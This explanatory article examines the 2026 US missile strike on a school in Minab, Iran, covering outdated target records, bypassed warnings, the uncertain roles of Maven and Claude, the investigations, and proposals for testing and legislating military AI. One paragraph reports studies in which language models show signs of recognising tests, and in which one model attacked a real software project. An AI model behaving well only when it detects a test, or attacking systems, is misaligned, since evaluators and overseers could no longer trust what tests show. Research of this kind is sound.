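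The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the main target database, kept the old label. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a report that Central Command officers created the strike's coordinates from the DIA's outdated data. Central Command trusted the DIA's identification of the building, which was based on a description at least ten years old.

Somebody should have rechecked the entry in that time, but the DIA had historically given Iran's navy a lower priority than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea (New York Times, 2026). Trump then made the navy one of the war's top priorities, so demand for targets shifted quickly to a part of the database that analysts had neglected. A commander who trusted all the records equally would have trusted these too much.

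The New York Times also found that the imagery used was seven years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its age can't be the whole explanation, because the fence, the entrances and the play area were already visible by 2019. Whoever used the picture either didn't study it closely or relied on the old label to interpret it.

### The analyst's note of 2019

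In 2019, an analyst used a digital intelligence tool to flag changes at the site, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. The tool had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its database entry.

The analyst presumably trusted the tool to pass the observation to whoever needed it, and targeting staff trusted the database to contain what the intelligence agencies knew. Neither assumption was unreasonable for someone who could see only one of the two systems. The usual way to correct the record was to send a change request to the organisation that owned it, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone did.

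The Los Angeles Times found that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database, MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. When Bloomberg asked about these flaws, the DIA did not directly address them and referred to the thorough work of its analysts.

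### From the target list to an approved strike

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how the compound was probably selected as a target. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said it would have been a "deliberate target", meaning one that staff choose in advance, and would have come from a list that Central Command has built up over decades. They were describing normal practice and did not claim to have seen the file.

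Military lawyers normally review the target list as one of several checks, and they would have removed the building if anyone had identified it as a school. But Just Security points out that a lawyer who starts from the DIA's label has no reason to look for an error.

In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers look at each target again. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for this comparison at Minab. Running the software only after a person notices something odd is a weakness in itself, because the software is good at detecting gradual changes that people tend to miss when they look at a single picture.

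The agencies' vote on the accuracy of a target's description was optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the opening strikes of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the command asked for this vote.

The most serious allegation, which CNN reported in July, is that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. The warning system itself apparently worked. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform and repeatedly prompted users to verify the intelligence again. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* attributes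 the decision to "expediency" in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. CNN's anonymous sources said that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike. The Pentagon has published nothing that would confirm or refute their account.

If the report is right, the commanders trusted that most old records were still correct, and most probably were. If one site in fifty changed its use each year (an invented rate), a record unchecked for ten years would have about an 82% chance of still being right. That makes a warning easy to dismiss, since dismissing it usually does no harm. But a commander who approves 100 such records would accept about 18 wrong ones, and nothing on the list shows which ones are wrong or whether one of them is a school.

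The time saved was modest. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, or one every minute and a half. Spending 20 minutes checking each of 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, which 42 people could cover in one eight-hour shift. Real checks may take longer, and the list must have included targets that nobody struck. Still, the school was a fixed building visible in satellite images, so staff could have started checking weeks earlier.

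Two other safeguards had weakened before the war. ProPublica reported that the Pentagon had been close to carrying out a plan for avoiding civilian deaths when Trump officials stalled it in 2025, and Amnesty International USA says that they slashed the programmes behind it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Nobody has shown that the missing staff would have caught this error, but with them, more people would have had a reason to ask what stood next to the base.

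A UN fact-finding mission gives a partly different account of why the US chose the building. The mission found that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The mission's account could be compatible with the stale record. A report of a naval officer "at the Minab base" would have seemed to fit a building that the database placed inside the base, and the report and the record would each have made the other look stronger.

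### The strike and the death toll

The missiles arrived between about 10:00 and 10:45 local time. Just Security, drawing on press reports, writes that three struck the compound in quick succession. After the first, the principal moved pupils to an interior prayer room and called parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. Munitions experts thought the fragments were consistent with Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the US is known to have used in this war.

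At this stage the people who fired the missiles trusted the approval, and the only check left was to look at the result of the first missile before releasing the others. It is unknown whether anyone could have done this, because the three missiles may have been programmed together. The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News. That finding rules out a missile that was aimed at the base next door and missed, and it is much more consistent with a wrong label than with a technical fault.

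There is no final count of the dead.

| Source of the figure | Killed in total | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian judiciary's news agency, 3 March | 150, if its categories are added up | "At least 110", but its 66 boys and 54 girls make 120 |
| Iranian authorities, as cited by Amnesty International | 168 | 119 pictured in a collage of 7 March |
| Iranian authorities, to the New York Times | At least 175 | No figure |
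| Iranian state media, as cited by CNN | 182 | 168 |
| UN mission, September | More than 150 | About 120 |

Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives the first two sets of figures. CNN's version differs from the others, probably because someone mistook the total of 168 for the number of children. The best-supported figure is about 120 children, though the counts are less independent than they look. Reuters attributes even the UN mission's numbers to Iranian officials. Human Rights Watch checked only some of the names itself, by matching lists of the dead with names and ages on body bags and caskets. Most reports call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school, yet the judiciary counted more boys than girls among the dead.

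### Was AI to blame?

Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of staff who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said these staff failed to recognise changes in the satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or didn't add it to the database. They also said the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and the compound was neither. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

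Crootof (2026) makes a similar argument in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. She compares Minab with the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital and a 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten misidentified civilians. The comparison supports her argument, as does the 1999 embassy bombing in Belgrade, where an outdated database misled reviewers and AI was not involved.

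*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account, which came six months after Albergotti's. According to officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation, the investigation identified four failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

These officials had an advantage over Albergotti's sources, who spoke in March, before the investigators had submitted a report. But "heavy reliance" could mean that Maven proposed the school as a target, that a language model summarised the file and left out its age, or only that staff accepted whatever appeared on the screen. The claim is also hard to reconcile with CNN's report, in which the software gave a correct warning and people overrode it. The two accounts could both be true if staff relied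 on the platform for its list of targets but ignored its warning that the list was old. They would then have trusted one function too much and another too little, and the general charge that they relied on "AI" would hide the difference.

Claude's role is also unclear. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. If a "point of interest" can become a target after a click or two, the two reports may describe the same thing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role the model had played, according to *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026). This fits the finding in the California case that the company can't see how the military uses its software.

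The Pentagon could settle it, since a platform of this kind would normally keep logs. Four kinds of record would help most.

| Record | Would support Albergotti's sources if | Would support Bloomberg's if |
|---|---|---|
| How the building got onto the first day's list | Staff took it from Central Command's existing list | Software proposed it or moved it up the ranking |
| What reviewers opened before approving it | They studied recent images and misread them | They accepted a label or summary without opening any |
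| What happened to the age warnings | A commander waived them for reasons unrelated to the display | The display buried them, or a summary left them out |
| Errors among targets that staff prepared without AI | They were just as common | They were clearly rarer |

The last comparison would be the most informative but the hardest to make, because staff may have used AI on easier or more urgent targets. Central Command could avoid this problem with a replay. It could give the same files to two similar teams, one with Maven and one without, and count how many of the outdated sites each team approved.

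Both accounts could be partly right. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and there is no public evidence that a model invented the target. But even without making a mistake, AI could have affected whether somebody caught the error in time. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that forces use these systems mainly to produce as many potential targets as possible. Unless a headquarters adds reviewers, more targets leave less time to review each one.

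Just Security suggests that AI may also have contributed if Maven took in the old DIA label without a step to verify it. The platform would then have "laundered" an existing error by making a ten-year-old guess look like fresh analysis. That is plausible, but it depends on what the screen displayed, which nobody outside the military has seen.

On present evidence, the old record and the decision to bypass the warnings explain most of what happened. A slower headquarters without AI might still have hit the school, because a naval base on a decades-old list was an obvious first-day target in a war where Iran's navy was a priority. AI's most likely contribution was making it practical to approve so many targets at once. Albergotti allows for this possibility, warning that reviewers may not keep up as the software compiles targets faster.

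### The investigations

The military usually assesses the effects of a strike in three stages. According to Cohen, it completed the first two within a week of the Minab strike, and they indicated that the US was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered this stage, which three sources told CNN was unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike.

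A US official told CNN that a full investigation replaced the third stage because the first review had made clear that the case needed one, led by someone outside Central Command and any agency involved in the strike. That reasoning has some merit, since the DIA would have been reviewing its own record. CNN's sources replied that the investigation and the third stage could have run at the same time. They also suspected that the decision was connected to a 2025 DIA assessment that had contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job.

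In March, National Public Radio reported that the military had opened the formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the US at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). A general from outside Central Command led it. Members of Congress say he submitted a first version in April, and Central Command has held it since. The US official told CNN that the delay was needed to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers. According to one source, Central Command "locked down" the interviews, and only a handful of officers could read them. Officers still choosing targets in Iran therefore couldn't learn from the mistake in any detail.

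Members of Congress have repeatedly asked for more information. In March, more than 120 Democratic members wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in the strikes and asked whether the Pentagon would investigate Minab as a war crime. In the summer, about two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported another demand on 13 July. Asked whether he would release the findings, Trump said he did not think there could be "a conclusive report".

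The UN mission reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the US had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission concluded that the US knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. It found no evidence that anyone had used the school for military purposes. The White House called the UN council behind the mission unserious, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

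Just Security had assumed that nobody in the chain knew the building was a school. It judged that a war crime would be hard to prove, because the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally requires the attacker to have acted with intent and knowledge. It thought dereliction of duty under US military law was a more realistic charge, since that requires only that someone had a duty to check and culpably failed to do so. The warnings that CNN reported don't show that commanders knew about the school, but they make it harder to argue that nobody had a reason to check.

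By early December 2026 the Pentagon had still not released its findings, and no officer had publicly taken responsibility. On 6 December, *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, referred to a lawsuit filed over the strike.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command has changed its procedures but has not published what went wrong. According to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the command worked with Palantir and the Maven office on dozens of changes to the Maven platform. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more open-source information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

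Open sources are probably the most valuable addition, because they don't come from the record under review. The school was visible in commercial satellite images and could be found online. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned targets have changed their use, and software that compares the list with public maps flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Staff would then have 67 sites to examine instead of 1,000, which would take about 22 hours at 20 minutes each. Those 67 would include 18 of the changed sites, but the software would miss the other two. An enemy could also list a false school on a public map, so a flag should lead to a closer look, not automatic removal from the target list.

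Albergotti's sources thus look right that AI is part of the remedy, whatever its part in the error. But if CNN's account is correct, there was already a warning about Minab, and commanders bypassed it. Better detection of outdated records changes little if a hurried officer can dismiss the alerts in bulk. The reported changes don't include a rule that a flagged target must wait until a named person has checked it, or a public count of how often commanders override a flag.

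Maven also can't correct the authoritative intelligence databases, so anyone who uses one of them without Maven will still see the old label until the record's owner changes it.

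## Testing and monitoring the whole process

Central Command's changes to Maven after Minab include software that flags problems in old intelligence. Engineers could test it on 1,000 records, 20 of them out of date, and count how many of the 20 it flags. Even if it flagged all 20, they still wouldn't know whether a planner with 90 files left at two in the morning would open a flagged record or dismiss the warning.

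A model test measures how often the output is right, while a process test measures how often the force makes the right decision with the people, records and deadlines it will have in war. The results can differ widely. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives and banned weapons past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The checkpoints had scanners, trained officers and written procedures, and tests of the scanners alone would probably not have revealed so many failures.

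### Designing a trial of the whole chain

A useful trial starts with realistic data, including duplicate records, missing dates and hazy video. Files from past operations are a good source, because staff have often since learned what was really in each building. The users should have the ordinary amount of training, and some should begin at the end of a night shift. No user should get more time per file than their commander would allow in war.

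Testers then plant errors at different points in the chain, such as a clinic that the database still lists as a barracks, a drone clock that runs an hour fast, or a correct warning buried among 50 trivial ones. Because they know where each error entered, they can trace how far it gets and who stops it. They need to work in a sealed copy of the databases, since a false record that leaked into the live system could get someone killed. They also need to include plenty of accurate files between the errors, or users will suspect everything.

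Tests of the whole process should score the final decision. In a hypothetical trial, two similar teams judge the same 200 files. Of these, 160 describe valid targets and 40 describe civilian sites that a planted error makes look military.

| | Rested team, 10 minutes a file | Tired team, 2 minutes a file |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's accuracy on the images | 90% | 90% |
| Planted errors caught, of 40 | 30 | 14 |
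| Sound targets approved, of 160 | 140 | 150 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 7% | 15% |

Testing the detector alone would give the same 90% for both teams. A trial that counted only sound targets would favour the tired team, which approved more of them. With only 40 planted errors, the rested team's true catch rate could plausibly be from 60% to 86%, and the tired team's from 22% to 50%. The difference is real, but its size is uncertain. A third team, working at the tired team's pace without the AI system, would help to show how much of the problem comes from the software.

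US Army researchers have already built parts of such a trial. Mezzacappa and colleagues had 26 soldiers use simulated armed machines in a virtual environment that included difficulties and errors from a table-top exercise and three weeks of mock combat, by day and night. At a live-fire event, they assigned soldiers to groups whose drones differed in how well they performed. Another 23 soldiers worked with several devices on a shared network, including an AI mission-planning system. Most of this work concerned weapons, and the researchers were studying trust, so a trial of decision support would still have to plant errors in the intelligence and score the targets that teams approved.

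### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a process goes through 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, because a process with a higher rate would probably have failed at least once. When no trial fails, the rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of trials.

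Epic Fury's 13,000 targets give a sense of what these limits allow.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Wrong targets this would allow in 13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 1,200 |
| 300 | 1% | About 130 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 13 |

The true failure rate may be far below 1% when 300 trials produce no failures, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. A single failure among them would raise the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

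Real trials rarely satisfy the assumptions behind the table. If the 300 findings come from ten drone flights, and whatever makes one finding wrong makes every finding from that flight wrong, the testers have only ten independent trials and the limit is 26%. If only 15 of the 300 findings were made in haze, the limit for haze is 18%. If scorers notice only half of the failures, the 1% limit becomes 2%.

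Repeated attempts at a test also weaken the evidence that a pass provides. A process that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If a supplier submits 14 versions that all have this failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. Whoever reads the result needs to know how many versions failed before one passed.

Simulation makes it easy to run large numbers of trials. Balis and O'Neill mention ARTUµ, an AI that went through more than a million training simulations in just over a month before its makers declared it mission ready. But even a million test runs without a failure would put a limit on the failure rate only in conditions like the simulator's. Balis and O'Neill also repeat a question from Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, about how anyone can test a system that keeps learning, and think it still has no satisfactory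 answer. Because such a system changes as it learns, 300 trials of Monday's version are weaker evidence about Friday's version.

Some language models show signs of recognising a test, a difficulty that image detectors don't have. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI's safety report as finding more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Their better behaviour may carry over to real work, or it may depend partly on recognising the test.

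Neither result is about summarising intelligence, and recognising a test may not affect how well a model reads a target file. But a headquarters that tests a language model on unusually tidy files can't rule out such an effect. It would learn more by testing the model on real files in the ordinary interface, with test cases mixed into the day's work.

### Watching the system in use

After a system is fielded, conditions start to differ from those in the trial. A drift alarm is software that warns staff when this happens. The simplest kind compares incoming data with the test data, for example by tracking how many images contain snow. It works within hours because nobody has to know the right answers, but it doesn't measure whether the change has reduced accuracy. It would also miss an error like the one at Minab, where the record didn't reflect a change to the building, unless somebody had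 designed it to compare the two.

Checking a random sample of findings is slower but measures accuracy directly. Suppose a detector is normally right in 80% of its findings, and staff check 20 findings a week and raise the alarm if 12 or fewer are correct. They would get a false alarm about once in 31 weeks. If accuracy fell to 60%, they would raise the alarm in less than two weeks on average. If it fell only to 70%, they would take about a month on average, which is most of a 38-day campaign. A larger sample would shorten the wait but take more staff time.

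Planted cases can be used to monitor people as well as software. Airport X-ray machines already insert pictures of weapons into scans of real bags and record whether the screener reports them. A targeting platform could similarly insert outdated records and log whether operators report them, as long as it removed every planted record before anyone could approve a strike based on it.

An updated model needs a new test even when its average accuracy improves. Suppose a new version of the detector corrects 60 of the old version's errors on 1,000 test images but gets 40 images wrong that the old version got right. Accuracy rises by two percentage points, but operators have no experience of the 40 new errors. Running both versions on the same images produces a list of the new errors, which is more useful to an operator than the new average.

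Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test, especially if they cover near misses, such as when an officer stops a strike on a false target at the last moment. But an analyst who expects a reprimand for nearly approving a strike on a clinic has a reason not to report it. US aviation encourages reporting by letting pilots who report their own unintentional violations avoid some penalties. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because it also rises when people become more willing to report.

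"Continuing trustworthiness" is a proposal to combine these measures in the way aviation does. Even after an aircraft has passed a test, its operator has to inspect it, repair it and report faults to keep it airworthy, and the regulator can order changes or ground every aircraft of that type. Under the same scheme, a detector's approval would lapse after a set time or a major update, its owner would have to investigate alarms, and an authority outside the chain of command could suspend it everywhere at once.

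Aviation also shows how such a system can fail. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety assessment had become a paperwork exercise, partly because people assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years was safe anyway. Commanders could easily make the same assumption about a detector after a year without incident. The comparison is also limited because engineers can measure how metal wears, but a model can become unreliable without changing at all, for example when the enemy repaints its trucks.

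### British and American rules

Britain's main rules on military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. The directive covers decision support as well as weapons. It requires assurance throughout a system's life, ethical risk assessments by teams, and the appointment of senior officers for responsible AI in the main defence organisations. These requirements suit process trust better than a single acceptance test does. But the directive doesn't set a general pass mark, so its effect depends on what each project accepts as enough evidence.

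American policy has put more weight on speed. The AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 called for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. A cell that ran ten whole-process trials a day would need all 30 days to complete 300, so the target leaves little time to find out whether a new model prevents errors. Keeping an old model in use during testing also has risks, because a better one may prevent errors in that time.

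The Pentagon also has fewer independent testers. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges whether equipment works in realistic conditions, from 94 staff to about 45. He argued that a review had found redundant work there. The cut weakened the office that checks tests, but it didn't halve the number of tests, because the armed services do much of the testing themselves. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), this year's budget request would also cut the office's funding by two thirds.

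The main US directive on autonomy, 3000.09, is about weapons. Toh (2025) notes in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* that the directive's strictest safeguard, review by senior leaders before development, applies only to systems that can select and engage targets without further human action. A platform that proposes 1,000 targets for people to approve is not covered by this safeguard. The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to rewrite the directive.

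Congress has also added some rules through the annual defence policy act. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act. Many promote faster adoption, while others require the Pentagon to develop standards, including a common framework for assessing models. Toh adds that the act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the autonomy directive. He calls the act's rules for intelligence agencies "threadbare" compared with White House guidance from 2024, which set out the risks agencies should reduce and how to reduce them, such as through independent evaluations.

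Current proposals go further. CSET's 2025 report *AI for Military Decision-Making*, the one most directly about decision support, recommends that forces limit each system to a defined scope, train its users on its weaknesses, and place responsible-AI officers in units. These officers could run the weekly sample and collect incident reports. They would need a way to report problems outside the unit, because their own commander may be the person asking for more targets.

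| Rule or proposal | What it covers | Main demand | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | All British defence AI | Assurance throughout a system's life | In force |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous US weapons | Human judgement, testing and senior review | In force, rewrite ordered |
| CSET's 2025 report | Decision support | Limited scope, training, officers in units | Recommendation |
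| Senate committee's 2027 defence bill | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Realistic tests, records of how systems select targets, a store of incident and near-miss reports | Proposed |

A separate Senate bill, Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), comes closest to requiring a whole-process test. It would require retesting after any significant software update or change in operating conditions, and public benchmarks for how people and machines perform together. The bill applies to autonomous weapons, but both rules would also suit Maven. The word "significant" could cause problems, because a supplier may consider an update minor even when it changes the errors operators see. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, think the senators' proposals still leave important gaps in civilian protection.

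Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits* that the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is largely about who decides the legal, ethical and safety limits for machines. Testing is easier to divide between supplier and military. The supplier can measure how often its model invents facts, but only the military can find out whether its own tired staff notice these errors.

### The duty to verify a target

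The law of war already requires some checking. Under Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military manual requires feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians.

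When Britain ratified the protocol, it took "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A patrol may have a few seconds and one view of a truck. A headquarters that has had a building on its list for years can look at new images, search public maps and call someone who knows the area. AI can make some of these checks much faster, and a check that takes a minute is harder to dismiss as impracticable than one that takes a day.

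The duty to verify targets applies to the whole system behind a decision as well as to the last person involved. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. But it advised against holding senior leaders criminally responsible for the bombing of the Chinese embassy, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. A force can therefore fail badly at verification even when no one person is clearly guilty of a crime.

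Testing matters because a commander can't judge how much more checking a finding needs without knowing how often such findings are wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they are doing the testing its lawful use depends on. Even if a system had a good average in last year's trial, the commander must still check the truck on the screen, though the average helps show where doubt remains.

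### The House bill and its second source

In July 2026, Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced a bill with co-sponsors from both parties that would make part of this duty a specific rule. The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Pentagon to identify who authorises, supervises and can stop any use of force involving an AI-enabled system. For five years, a commander or operator would also have to verify each of the system's targets with a second source or data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". Missile defence and other defences against incoming weapons would be exempt.

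A second, non-AI source would help most when a model has invented something or misread an image. It offers much less protection against a bad record, because the rule requires the source to be non-AI but not independent. People created the database entry that placed the Minab school inside a naval base, so an officer could have cited it as the non-AI source. By contrast, software that compared a recent satellite image with public maps might have revealed the mistake. A better rule would require evidence that doesn't come from the first sensor or record, along with the date of the last observation.

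The bill also defines autonomous weapons but not "AI-enabled system". Its language seems broad enough to cover a strike that began with a Maven finding, though the Pentagon could argue that Maven is only advisory.

On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was apparently the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and none represented the Pentagon. The witnesses' warning is also a fair criticism of the House bill, because an officer can consult a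 second source as hastily as she can click "approve".

The bill has not become law. The U.S. House of Representatives referred it to the Armed Services Committee on 16 July and does not appear to have voted on it since. Such rules are most likely to pass as part of the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*. The House passed its version of that bill in July, mostly along party lines (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). The House version includes a measure on AI incidents and vulnerabilities. However, a Senate vote to begin debate on the Senate's version failed, 50 to 46, on 14 July, according to MeriTalk.

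Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released new versions of the defense authorization bill on 8 December, with differences still to settle. The research and testing part of the House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on deputy directors for the operational test office and on regional test hubs, but none of its section headings mentions verifying targets.

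In June, Representative Yassamin Ansari proposed an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) that would require the Pentagon to report false positives, false negatives and other AI errors in the Iran strikes up to 10 June. The report would provide the error rates that officials have so far left out of their public accounts.

### What checking costs

In *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Eric Wesley, a retired Army general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence company, argue against rigid approval rules. They accept that people must remain responsible, and they note that the House bill's wording leaves room for judgement at different points. But they worry that the Pentagon could turn the bill into a demand for approval in the final seconds. They argue that an operator who has been awake for 18 hours can't review anything properly in that time, so her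 approval becomes a formality. While she decides, the target may escape or fire, and an enemy that accepts no such limits may act first.

They also cite John Murray, a retired general who headed Army Futures Command. He recalled that a young soldier could qualify as a tank gunner after correctly sorting 80% of vehicle flash cards into friend and foe, while experimental algorithms scored about 98.8% on recognition tasks. If machines make fewer mistakes, a rule that slows them down or lets people overrule them could increase civilian deaths.

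The argument is stronger for a large war. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, says a targeting system built for counter-insurgency is unlikely to be useful against an opponent like China, because the pace and scale would be so different.

Wesley and Poynton are right about the ritual click, but staff can check a building against a second source weeks before a strike. Murray's figures come from different tests, and even 98.8% accuracy isn't enough where targets are rare. Among the 10,000 sites, of which 100 are military, a detector that is 98.8% accurate on both military and non-military sites would produce about 99 correct findings and 119 false ones. A person who is 80% accurate on both would produce 80 correct findings and 1,980 false ones. The machine should screen the sites first, but more than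 half of its findings would still be wrong without a further check.

Whether a check is worth the delay depends on how often findings are wrong and how quickly targets move. Suppose a check removes 80% of false findings, but the delay lets 10% of real launchers escape. If 80 of 100 findings are real, the check prevents 16 wrong strikes and loses eight launchers. If 99 are real, it prevents fewer than one wrong strike and loses about ten launchers. Launchers that escape may be used to kill people too, so in the second case the check could easily lead to more deaths than it prevents.

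Wesley and Poynton want the strongest requirements for direct human review in populated areas and wherever a system selects people as targets. That covers many of the cases where a second source would help most. They would allow more autonomy against clearly military equipment in a bounded area, where findings are more often right.

Real figures would do more to settle the argument than invented ones. The House bill would require the Pentagon to report how far the new rules had delayed or prevented the use of force, which would cover the launchers that escaped, but it would not require a count of the wrong strikes that the checks had stopped.
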